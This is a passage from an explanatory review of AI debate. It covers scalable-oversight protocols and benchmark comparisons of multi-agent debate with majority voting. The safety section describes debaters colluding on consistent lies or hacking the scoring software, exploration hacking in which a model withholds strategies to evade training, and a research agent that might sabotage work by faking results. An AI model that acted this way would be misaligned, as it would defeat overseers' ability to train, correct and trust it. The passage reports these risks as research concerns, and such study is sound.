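Two later designs address the problem, but each has a drawback. In the 2023 protocol, an honest debater can win without much more computation than it takes to solve the task, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. However, the debaters have to be able to write out a complete argument that people could check. For the software change, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

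The prover-estimator debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025 avoids writing everything out. Alice still breaks the argument into smaller claims, but Bob estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of looking for the flaw. Alice must then pick one of Bob's estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the RSA-2048 case, Bob could give each of Alice's two claims an even chance. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she can't show that Bob's estimates are wrong, and Bob wins if neither side can find a flaw.

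But Bob can also defeat a correct argument by giving many of its claims probabilities that are slightly too low. The method therefore works only for stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change when the probabilities of their parts change slightly. A programmer could meet this condition with many overlapping tests, so that doubts about any one of them hardly matter. The judge will reject a true conclusion if the only arguments for it are unstable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider erring on the side of safety. Their July 2026 version corrects the main theorem, which was wrong because of how they had defined stability.

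Irving, one of the authors, said in a June 2026 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours that the problem had no good solution yet. Irving added that it could affect any method of scalable oversight, because all of them rely on a model being able to explain what is wrong with an answer.

### Debaters who hold back

The debaters may be copies of one model, so they might help each other instead of competing. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both were honest, but decided this would make the problem worse. Because there is no independent test of honesty, the two could agree on consistent lies and both collect the reward. A zero-sum game removes that shared reward. One debater might still hack the software so that both always win. The other could win by reporting the attempt, but that assumes it prefers a single win to winning every debate.

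Models could also hold back without any agreement between them. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) call it exploration hacking when a model avoids certain successful strategies so that training won't reinforce them. A debater might, for example, never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. It would lose some debates as a result, but training couldn't correct this because it can reinforce only what a model tries.

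### What debate needs besides itself

Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute set out what else would have to be true for debate training to make a model safe. They sketched a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They imagined an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in a data center with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, the agent works on it for perhaps 12 hours and returns a paper, and the developers then reset the data center.

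The argument has four parts. Training has made the agent good at the debate game; an agent that is good at the game rarely gives wrong answers; it stays that way while in use; and rare errors can't add up to a disaster in this setting. These claims rest on several assumptions.

| Debate also needs | Because otherwise | State of the matter according to Buhl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the debaters have tried the best strategies | They may be holding back | Nobody knows how to get this evidence; they list early ideas |
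| A protocol that obfuscated arguments can't beat | A false answer can win | They are optimistic about prover-estimator debate, if arguments are stable |
| Good human judgments | Training would reinforce people's systematic mistakes | They expect this to be among the hardest parts |
| Continued training while the agent is in use | The agent may become less honest after its original training | Debates on the agent's answers and actions would supply the training signal |
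| A setting where a few errors do little harm | One bad action could be enough for a disaster | Plausible for the closed data center, unlikely for the most dangerous systems |

Some of the remedies are also incomplete on their own. Prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination, so Alice could define a word one way in one claim and another way in the next. Buhl and colleagues hope that a future protocol will combine the two. They also worry that debate might reject good plans because some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which projects are promising, comes from long experience and is hard to defend step by step.

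They don't think anyone can make a strong safety argument from the sketch with current techniques. In a post about the paper, UK AISI lists basic open questions, including whether training reliably reaches equilibrium and whether obfuscated arguments appear as often as the theory predicts.

Michael doubts that debate would be enough even if it made models truthful. A user's instructions may not capture what the user wants, and what the user wants now may differ from what they would want after thinking it over. The judge of a debate can't see either difference, so the judge can't reward a model for getting them right.

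## Whether discussion beats voting at equal cost

Du and colleagues gave debate twice as many model calls as majority vote. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues repeated that study's school-mathematics test with more answers in the majority vote. They kept the original prompt and an early version of gpt-3.5-turbo, but used all 1,319 GSM8K test problems instead of 100.

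| Responses per problem | Majority vote, % correct | Debate among three agents, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7 (a single answer) | |
| 3 | 82.5 | |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 |

With six responses, the debate scored 6.5 points higher than a single answer. It scored 0.7 points higher than a vote of three, the comparison Du and colleagues made, but 2.1 points lower than a vote of six, which uses the same number of responses. Another round of discussion did not improve the debate's score, while the vote gained almost three points from three more samples. Huang and colleagues conclude that discussion among copies is another way of finding the answer most of them favor, with the models themselves counting the votes.

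The choice of comparison also explains why favorable results for debate keep appearing. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that debate in the style of Du and colleagues improves on single-agent methods for most datasets and models, but voting usually improves on them too.

### Three ways to count the cost

Researchers who try to compare discussion and voting fairly can match the number of calls, the tokens the models write, or the total tokens they read and write, and each choice gives a different budget.

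Suppose *N* agents answer a question of *Q* tokens and then discuss it for *T* rounds, and every response is *L* tokens long. The debate makes *N*(*T* + 1) calls. In a vote with as many calls, each call processes the question and generates an answer, for a total of *N*(*T* + 1)(*Q* + *L*) tokens. The debate uses that many tokens too, but each of its *NT* revisions also takes all *N* responses from the previous round as input, which adds *N*²*TL* tokens.

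With three agents, two rounds, a 100-token question and 300-token responses, the vote uses 3,600 tokens and the debate uses 9,000. Both methods make nine calls and write 2,700 tokens, but the debate uses two and a half times as many tokens in total, enough for a vote with 22 samples. With five agents the ratio rises to 3.5, because the extra reading grows with the square of the number of agents.

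In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, debates in which three agents each answered three times wrote 1.06 times as many tokens as nine independent samples. Counting the tokens read as well, the debates used 3.4 times as many, and they took 1.6 times as long. Companies that sell access to models usually charge less for tokens read than for tokens written, so the debates would cost less than 3.4 times as much. Even so, a test that matches only calls or written tokens gives debate an advantage, because it leaves out the extra reading.

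### Tests on many benchmarks

Huang and colleagues tested debate on only one kind of problem. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, tested it on seven datasets, three of them medical, again with gpt-3.5-turbo. No method was best on all seven. With the best settings for each dataset, the method of Du and colleagues scored 64% on medical licensing questions, compared with 60% for self-consistency, but on the medical part of MMLU it scored 73%, compared with 78% for self-consistency.

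A user with a new kind of question can't pick settings that way, so Smit and colleagues also chose them on other datasets of the same type. With those settings, self-consistency was one of the two best methods on the medical questions. On the other questions, a single agent did better than every debate method except the one with an assigned opponent. Debate was more sensitive to its settings than the alternatives were, and by adjusting how readily the agents agreed, they could sometimes make it more accurate than every method without debate.

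Zhang, Cui et al. (2025) ran the broadest early test, in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* They tested five debate methods, including those of Du et al., Liang et al. and Chan et al., on nine benchmarks with four models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Each debate used about six model calls per question, and they repeated every experiment three times.

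The simplest method compared with debate was chain-of-thought prompting, in which one agent is told to think step by step and answers once. Across 36 combinations of four models and nine benchmarks, no debate method was significantly better than this single answer in more than 20% of cases. Debate usually beat an agent that answered without the instruction, doing so in 34 of 45 cases with GPT-4o-mini. This matches the earlier favorable reports, many of which used such an agent as their baseline.

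The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini on the seven benchmarks where a vote is possible. The last column comes from another experiment, where Zhang and colleagues told the debating agents to think step by step as well.

| % correct, GPT-4o-mini | One step-by-step answer | Majority vote | Debate as in Du and colleagues | The same debate, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.7 | 82.1 | 74.7 | 84.1 |
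| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 62.8 | 66.3 | 62.8 | 65.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 82.9 | 83.8 | 80.7 | 83.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 93.5 | 93.9 | 90.8 | 93.7 |
| AGIEval (entrance exams) | 66.4 | 67.1 | 64.3 | 66.8 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 95.7 | 94.9 | 94.7 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 72.9 | 74.0 | 75.4 | 75.4 |

The vote beat the original debate on every benchmark except MATH. But only the voters had the step-by-step instruction, so the comparison mixes the effect of discussion with that of the prompt. When the debaters had it too, the debate led on MMLU and MATH and trailed by a point or less elsewhere. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, the vote scored 80.4%, the original debate 77.7% and the step-by-step debate 80.5%. With this model, the prompt accounts for the whole average deficit, and discussion is about as good as voting.

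Across all four models, the vote beat the original debate in 21 of 28 comparisons. Six of the seven exceptions come from Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the open models. Discussion may work better with larger models, but the vote's scores for this model are odd. On GSM8K, a single step-by-step answer was right 92.1% of the time, while a vote among such answers was right 83.2% of the time. A vote should not normally score nine points below a single sample, so something else may have gone wrong, perhaps in how the program extracted the answers.

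Zhang and colleagues also tried more agents and more rounds, but going from three agents to nine, or from two rounds to four, seldom changed the outcome. Accuracy improved more steadily with extra tokens under voting.

### What discussion does to the first answers

Choi and colleagues instead compared a vote on five agents' initial answers with a second vote after the agents had discussed the question. They used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and three arrangements in which agents read all the other responses, only some of them, or a central agent's summary answer. For each model, the table shows the debate with the best average, which in both cases lasted two rounds.

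| % correct | Qwen2.5-7B, vote | Qwen2.5-7B, debate | Llama 3.1 8B, vote | Llama 3.1 8B, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 81.3 |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 79.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 80.2 |
| MMLU, formal logic | 54.0 | 55.6 | 51.6 | 46.8 |
| HellaSwag (likeliest continuation of a text) | 80.3 | 80.3 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.0 | 85.7 | 78.0 | 75.7 |
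| HH-RLHF (which reply people preferred) | 48.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 52.7 |
| Average | 76.9 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 69.9 |

Voting was more accurate on average in this test, even though it used five responses and debate used fifteen. Choi and colleagues present the result as evidence that voting accounts for most of the accuracy gain in multi-agent debate. They also prove that, in a simplified mathematical model of debate, discussion leaves an agent's expected accuracy unchanged.

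With Qwen2.5-7B, however, the vote's whole average lead comes from the two mathematics tasks. In arithmetic, nearly all the answers were correct before discussion, but a quarter were wrong after it. On the other five benchmarks, the debate matched or beat the vote, by 1.3 points on average. A vote of fifteen might have closed that gap, but Choi and colleagues didn't run one. With Llama 3.1 8B, the debate in the table led only on HH-RLHF, where all the scores are close to chance.

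Longer discussions lowered accuracy further. When the Qwen agents read all the responses, their average fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five. The gap between debate and voting was smaller with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. On GSM8K, the vote scored 94.3% and the best debate 94.0%, and on HellaSwag they tied.

### The tests of 2026

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* made the comparison missing from these experiments by matching each debate, in which three agents answered three times each, with a vote of nine samples from the same model. The 23 open models ranged from Qwen3-0.6B to Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters but uses 17 billion at a time. Over four tasks, debate averaged 84.4% and voting 84.8%. They were within a point of each other on arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU. On CommonsenseQA, voting scored 80.6% and debate 78.3%, the only statistically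 significant difference.

Discussion did improve on the agents' first answers here. In ten mixed teams, a vote over three first answers was right 84.6% of the time, and one exchange of responses raised that to 87.2%. Further rounds added almost nothing. Discussion tied with voting because extra samples improved accuracy as much for the same number of calls.

Mixing models didn't change this result much. Eighty teams of three different models averaged 88.4% after debate, while votes over nine samples from the same models averaged 89.4%. Debate led by 0.4 points in teams made up entirely of strong models. Five-agent teams drawn from four models did about as well with debate as with voting.

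The study also found two technical faults that could mislead anyone running such a test. A debate's transcript grows each round, and if the models reason at length, it can fill the space they have for reading and writing. The agents then return empty answers, which count as wrong. In one set of comparisons, this made debate look 1.8 points worse than voting, and the gap disappeared when the models had more space.

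The second fault favored debate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, debate initially led voting by 3.2 points. Some of the models had a limit on how long they could reason, and independent samples often hit it before reaching an answer. Agents in a debate could finish sooner by building on the other responses. With the proper limit, voting scored 54.9% and debate 54.3%.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, used a different control. Ten copies of a model answered, revised twice and voted. In the debate condition, each copy read the other nine responses before revising, and in the control condition it saw only its own. The difference between the conditions therefore measures the effect of reading the other responses. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which is GSM8K with larger and less common numbers, and from five difficult MMLU subjects.

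| | Revising alone, % correct | Debate, % correct | Tokens per problem, alone | Tokens per problem, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0 | 58.8 | 5,396 | 18,240 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3 | 20.7 | 10,707 | 23,816 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0 | 39.3 | 5,335 | 17,809 |
| MMLU subjects, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.7 | 60.7 | 6,170 | 17,401 |
| MMLU subjects, Ministral 3 8B | 65.3 | 62.0 | 12,831 | 28,631 |
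| MMLU subjects, Llama 3.1 8B | 47.7 | 45.0 | 7,009 | 18,723 |

Debate was less accurate in all six cases, though the two Llama differences could be due to chance, and it used between 2.2 and 3.4 times as many tokens. In another condition, the agents read reasoning about unrelated problems before revising. On GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate after reading this unrelated reasoning (63.2%) than after reading other agents' work on the problem it was solving.

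Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard is somewhat suspect because agents could write only 350 tokens per turn. Under the same limit on the MMLU questions, 82% of Ministral's debate responses were unusable because the model ran out of tokens before stating an answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the limit to 1,024 tokens for MMLU but not for GSM-Hard. The agents also saw only about the first 140 tokens of one another's reasoning, which gave them little to learn from.

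A token limit caps how much a method can write, but the method may write far less. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) allowed each method at most 960 tokens per question. The methods were a single answer, a vote over three samples, and a debate between two agents with a moderator. The models were again Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B.

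| % correct | One answer | Vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (questions linking several facts), Llama | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| MuSiQue, Ministral | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| GSM8K, Ministral | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

Debate came first in one of the four cases, on MuSiQue, where it had the advantage of using more tokens. The typical debate there used 422 to 518 tokens, and the typical vote used 26 to 117. The token ceiling may have hurt debate on GSM8K, where each agent had to fit its first solution into 192 tokens. Hu and colleagues trace Ministral's poor voting result on GSM8K to a randomness setting that produced broken arithmetic.

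Debate beat voting in only one case, Llama on 300 MuSiQue questions, where it corrected 47 wrong votes and spoiled 37 right ones. The net gain came from questions on which the three samples had given three different answers, where debate corrected 16 votes and spoiled 2. A vote has no majority to go on there, so there are few right answers to spoil. But the other 31 corrections came on questions where at least two samples had agreed on a wrong answer, so a program that started a debate only after complete disagreement would miss them.

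The most favorable of these results comes from law. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell if a legal statement follows from articles of Japanese law. For example, one article lets people cancel contracts made by an adult under guardianship, except for purchases of daily necessities, so it does not follow that a guardian can cancel those purchases. Three agents with different expert personas discussed each statement until they agreed. If they had not agreed after a set number of rounds, they took a ranked vote.

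With Qwen3-30B-A3B, discussion until agreement scored 88.5%, compared with 80.7% for self-consistency. With Qwen3-8B, discussion followed by a vote scored 89.4%, compared with 83.0% for self-consistency. Even the better version of debate scored lower than self-consistency with the other two models, with 88.6% against 90.0% for Qwen3-32B and 68.5% against 73.1% for Llama 3.1 8B.

The two wins are large, but the vote was a weak baseline. It used only three samples, and Nguyen and colleagues drew them at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model give nearly the same response every time. For Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama 3.1 8B, the vote had the same average score as a single answer that followed the standard steps of legal reasoning. Voting can't help when the samples don't differ, and only the debating agents had personas to vary their answers. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit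 of discussion from the benefit of variety. A vote among the three personas before any discussion would have separated the two.

### How the case for debate holds up

Supporters of debate can reply that these experiments tested poor versions of it. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of 141 studies, gives them some support. It finds that most researchers have every agent read every response word for word and then settle the result by vote, and that they use this narrow design by convention rather than because anyone compared the alternatives. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, attribute debate's failures to incentives that reward agents for winning or for agreeing too soon.

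Better protocols help, but mostly they bring debate up to the level of voting. The step-by-step instruction did this for GPT-4o-mini. When Choi and colleagues changed their debates so that agents leaned toward the majority's answer, the best average for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 73.8% to 76.3%, still just under the 76.9% from voting. The main evidence that a protocol can beat voting is the gain Zhao and colleagues report for their chosen teams at equal budget. Zhang and colleagues also expect teams of different models to do better than copies of the same model.

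Another reply is that the benchmarks are too easy. If a single answer is right 95% of the time, discussion can barely improve accuracy. This is a fair complaint about GSM8K with recent models, but debate did no better than voting on harder tests. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, debate and voting tied on GPQA Diamond, and voting scored 62.8% on MMLU-Pro to debate's 60.8%. Debate also did badly on GSM-Hard.

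Zhang and colleagues have a better version of the complaint. They point out that most benchmark questions depend on a single piece of knowledge, such as how to work out a percentage markup, which an agent either has or doesn't. Discussion might help more when different agents have different parts of the answer. MuSiQue comes closer to testing this because its questions link several facts, and debate's one win in the study by Hu and colleagues was on MuSiQue. But copies of a model reading the same text all have the same information, so even MuSiQue is a limited test of the idea.

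The reply about model size is harder to dismiss. Nearly all the models in these experiments are small, old or both, so the results provide little direct evidence about the leading models of 2026. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* defends the choice by arguing that there is nothing left to measure when a frontier model scores near the top of a benchmark. That is true of standard benchmarks, but frontier models still get plenty of other problems wrong.

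The evidence is mixed on whether larger models help debate beat voting. Debate beat voting with Llama 3.1 70B, though there are doubts about that vote, and it did slightly better than voting in teams of strong models. It tied with voting when the agents were Qwen2.5-32B and lost when they were Qwen3-32B. In a preliminary test, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that Qwen2.5-32B agents adopted the most common answer even more often than the smaller models did.

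Work on stronger models shows that communication can beat independent attempts, though the example here is not a debate. In *WybeCoder* (2026), agents running on GPT-5 wrote programs and proofs that the programs are correct. They divided each task into smaller goals and shared their progress. Up to about 1,200 calls, giving all the calls to one team worked better than splitting them between two independent teams. For a single agent working step by step, a fresh attempt became the better choice after only 22 calls. Agents in a team can build on one another's finished pieces and use proofs to check whether each piece is right, which agents that only exchange opinions about an answer cannot do.

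Tasks such as writing a summary or an essay have no answers to count, so debate's tie with voting on multiple-choice questions may not apply to them. A fair test on these tasks would compare debate with writing several independent drafts and then choosing or combining them.

Debate shows little benefit in the few results on open-ended tasks. Choi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B agents discuss summaries of news articles, and the best agent's score, measured by word overlap with a human-written summary, barely changed over three rounds. On the programming problems in HumanEval, GPT-4o-mini solved 78.0% with one step-by-step answer and 68.1% after debate in the style of Du and colleagues. A more elaborate method called AgentVerse reached 85.6%, but it also ran the programs and showed the agents the results, which discussion alone can't provide.

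*Beyond Symmetric Agents* reused the task of writing biographies of computer scientists from the first debate experiments. Of the claims that judges could check, 54.6% were correct in a biography by a single agent and 55.6% were correct after debate. Pooling the claims from nine independent biographies gave 64.6%. Part of the higher figure comes from the pooling itself, since one bad draft has less effect among nine, but voting has the same advantage on questions with a single answer.

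## Why discussion often adds little, and when it adds something

Discussion improved the agents' first answers in some of these experiments and made them worse in others, but it rarely beat a vote that used the same amount of compute. Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model of agents that only count one another's answers.

### Agents that only count

In the model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its weight. In each round of discussion, the agent looks at everyone's latest answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it. It then answers again using the new weights.

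Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the only wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. If it sees four right answers and one wrong one, its weights become 7 and 3, and it will be right 70% of the time in the next round. If it sees two right answers and three wrong ones, its weights become 5 and 5, and it will be right 50% of the time.

To find what happens on average, let *w* be the weight on the right answer and *s* the total weight, so that the agent's belief in the right answer is *p* = *w*/*s*. The agent then sees *n* answers. If all the agents are identical, each of those answers is right with probability *p*, and on average *np* of them are right. The agent's expected new belief is

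(*w* + *np*) / (*s* + *n*) = (*sp* + *np*) / (*s* + *n*) = *p*.

So discussion changes beliefs, but the changes cancel out on average. A quantity that behaves like this is called a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's money, which goes up and down in a fair game but has no expected gain.

The result holds when the agents are identical and all read one another. It can fail if, for example, they are arranged in a line and read only their neighbors, because their beliefs then diverge. If the agents start with different beliefs, the team's overall belief still stays constant on average, as long as every agent reads all the others and all have the same total weight.

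Voting does raise accuracy in this model. If the right answer has the largest weight, a vote among enough independent agents is almost certain to select it, even if each agent is right less than half the time.

### A round of discussion among five agents

The figures below are calculated from the model, not measured in experiments. With five agents and weights of 3 and 2, each agent is right 60% of the time before any discussion, and a majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. Every agent then reads all five answers.

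| Right answers among the first five | How often this happens, % | New weights, right and wrong | Each agent right in the next round, % | Next vote right, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3 and 7 | 30 | 16.3 |
| 1 | 7.7 | 4 and 6 | 40 | 31.7 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 5 and 5 | 50 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 34.6 | 6 and 4 | 60 | 68.3 |
| 4 | 25.9 | 7 and 3 | 70 | 83.7 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 8 and 2 | 80 | 94.2 |
| Average | | | 60.0 | 66.7 |

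Average accuracy is still 60%, but the vote has fallen from 68.3% to 66.7%. A vote works best when mistakes are independent, but the agents now have the same weights, which depend on the same five answers, so they tend to be right or wrong together.

The loss is small because discussion also corrects many wrong votes. If only two of the first answers were right, the first vote was wrong, but the vote after discussion has an even chance of being right. If four were right, the first vote was right, and the vote after discussion is wrong about one time in six. Over all questions, discussion changes 14.1% of votes from wrong to right and 15.6% from right to wrong.

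A second round would lower the vote's accuracy slightly further, to 66.2%. If the agents instead used the first round's five extra calls to generate independent answers, a vote over all ten answers, with ties broken by coin toss, would be right 73.3% of the time.

Discussion also makes agreement less informative. All five agents agree on a wrong answer 1.0% of the time before the discussion and 1.9% of the time after it, so a user who trusts unanimous answers would be misled almost twice as often.

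### What counting leaves out

Real agents read one another's reasons as well as their answers, while agents in the model only count answers. ChatGPT, for instance, solved the download problem using a fact from Bard's wrong solution. An agent in the model would only have added one to the weight of Bard's wrong answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, which builds on the model, lists this simplification among its limitations. The model also leaves out what an agent might work out by thinking about the problem again.

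Choi and colleagues tested the prediction by tracking the average accuracy of five Qwen2.5-7B agents over five rounds. Accuracy stayed within about a point on four of seven benchmarks, fell by between four and five points on arithmetic and GSM8K, and fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic.

The tracking also appears to start after the first exchange. Single answers averaged 81.4% in arithmetic and 87.1% on GSM8K, whereas the first tracked round averaged 54.0% and 77.4%. The multiple-choice benchmarks showed no such drop. The model describes the multiple-choice results fairly well, but in mathematics something made these agents less accurate than counting would have.

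The results of a closer test fit the model better. Choi and colleagues tested agents on formal logic, with each agent reading only some of the others' answers, and ran each round five times from the same starting point. Across two language models and three rounds, average accuracy over the five runs stayed within 2.3 points of the accuracy before the round.

They also measured how much accuracy could improve if agents updated their answers better. In their oracle variant, a program that knows the correct answers stops agents from changing a correct answer but lets them change a wrong one. After five rounds in which every agent read all the responses, this raised the average accuracy from about 71% to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for a vote on the first answers. On formal logic, the score rose from 50.0% to 68.3%.

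Nobody could use the oracle variant in practice, since it needs the answers in advance. It also gives a generous upper bound on accuracy, because an agent that reaches the right answer by luck gets to keep it. Even so, its score of 59.7% on HH-RLHF shows that many wrong agents hardly changed their answers. Each question there has only two options, so an agent that guessed afresh each round would almost always find the right one within five rounds.

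### Why discussion can help weak groups and hurt strong ones

If real agents depart from counting, their average accuracy can rise or fall. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a simple rule for which will happen. Let *u* be the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in a round, and *v* the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. If both stay constant, accuracy moves toward

*u* / (*u* + *v*).

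Suppose wrong agents correct themselves 20% of the time and right agents lose their answer 10% of the time. The formula gives two thirds. A group that starts at 60% gains 8 points from corrections and loses 6, so it rises to 62%. A group that starts at 80% gains only 4 points and loses 8, so it falls to 76%. The rates are the same in both groups, but the stronger group has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct.

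This may be why results differ so much between benchmarks. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* compares 62 datasets and finds that debate tends to help more on those where the model is less accurate. The first answers also vary more on these datasets. But variety alone predicts very little of the gain from discussion. Across 26,624 debates, the correlation between the two was 0.07 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 for Llama 3.1 8B.

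Experiments on conformity show that an agent's chance of changing its answer depends on how many others disagree, contrary to what the rule assumes.

### Giving way to the others

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested teams of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% on MMLU on their own. Each team voted on its first answers, discussed them for two rounds and voted again. Every figure is an average over five samples of 100 questions.

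| Vote before and after discussion, % correct | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One of each model | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
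| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |

Across all ten teams tested, discussion lowered the vote's accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons, including every one on CommonsenseQA. Many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. The clearest case of discussion hurting a team with a majority of stronger agents is the team of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent, which lost between seven and eight points on every benchmark.

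When agents changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. That alone doesn't show poor judgment, since a team that is mostly right has more right answers to lose. Agents were less likely to abandon a right answer the more other agents agreed with it, which is better evidence of conformity. Some agents that kept a right answer through the first round gave it up in the second.

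Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would earn a payoff for every correct answer and should maximize it. The agents abandoned no fewer correct answers, and in many cases they abandoned more.

Stronger models are better at breaking from a wrong majority, but they still usually fail. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave teams of agents logic puzzles and recorded each agent's position before and after every exchange. Agents that began in a correct majority were still right afterward more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong and an agent had sided with it, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0%. For the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the figure was as low as 3.6%.

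An agent that can't judge the arguments can sensibly follow the majority if the others are usually right, but this fails when the majority is wrong. Wu and colleagues found that groups rarely overturned a wrong majority, but doing so had the strongest link with getting a puzzle right.

Newer models may have the opposite problem of hardly changing their positions. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had two or three agents discuss 50 opinion questions, such as whether a university education matters more for boys than for girls. The teams used GPT-5.6 models, sometimes alongside the open models Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. A program told the agents in each turn whether to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

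The instructions greatly affected what the agents said about one another's arguments. Across teams, agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies but only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. But their answers to the questions barely changed. Qian found that an agent's first and last choices were the same in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases.

In one exchange, both agents completely disagreed with the claim that university matters more for boys. The GPT-5.6 agent still objected to two of Inkling's reasons, including the claim that university is a fundamental right. Inkling dropped that claim but kept its answer. An exchange like this would not change a vote, even though the transcript looks like a productive argument.

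Opinion questions have no correct answers, so Qian's results can't show whether the agents were right to keep their positions. Agents that start out agreeing also have little reason to switch, and without instructions about tone, these agents strongly agreed with most of what they read. But the results show that heated disagreement in a transcript is poor evidence that the agents are reconsidering.

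### Giving more weight to confident agents

Counting answers gives each one equal weight. If agents reported how confident they were, and confident answers were more often right, the other agents could give those answers more weight. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* proves that expected belief in the right answer then rises from round to round.

Suppose that, in the five-agent example, each right answer comes with enough confidence to count twice, while each wrong answer counts once. By the same kind of calculation as before, one round of discussion raises average accuracy from 60% to 68.3%, and a vote taken afterward is right 78.7% of the time. But if right answers also count double in the first vote, two of them outweigh three wrong ones, and that vote is right 91.3% of the time with no discussion. Good confidence ratings would improve discussion, but they wouldn't by themselves be a reason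 to prefer it to voting.

Overconfident models make such ratings hard to get. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, argue that a program that passes on only the confident answers can therefore make conformity worse. They instead train a controller to choose, after each round, which responses each agent reads next.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* instead trains the agents to give better ratings and to use them. It also makes the first answers more varied by drawing ten and picking the five that differ most from one another. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the chance that at least one of the five was correct from 79% to 91%.

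| Average over six benchmarks, % correct | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate, five agents | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Majority vote of five | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Debate from varied first answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Debate with both changes | 76.0 | 70.8 |

Both changes bring debate from below voting to slightly above it. But the comparison favors debate, because five agents answering over five rounds make many more calls than a vote of five, and the voters had no training. The main results also don't include a vote weighted by the trained agents' confidence, which would show whether discussion still helps once their confidence ratings are good.

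### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Some of the largest gains from discussion came on the same logic puzzles where agents conformed so much. In each puzzle, agents have to work out several characters' roles from what the characters say. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either.

In one puzzle, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, and Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth. Olivia says that exactly one of Rachel and Violet is truthful. Peter makes a more complicated claim about the numbers of knaves and liars, and the puzzle includes a hint that there is exactly one spy. Finding the roles takes some trial and error, but if an agent proposes that Rachel and Violet are knights, Olivia a knave and Peter the spy, the others can check each statement. Rachel's and Violet's are true, Olivia's is false, and Peter, as the spy, may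 say anything.

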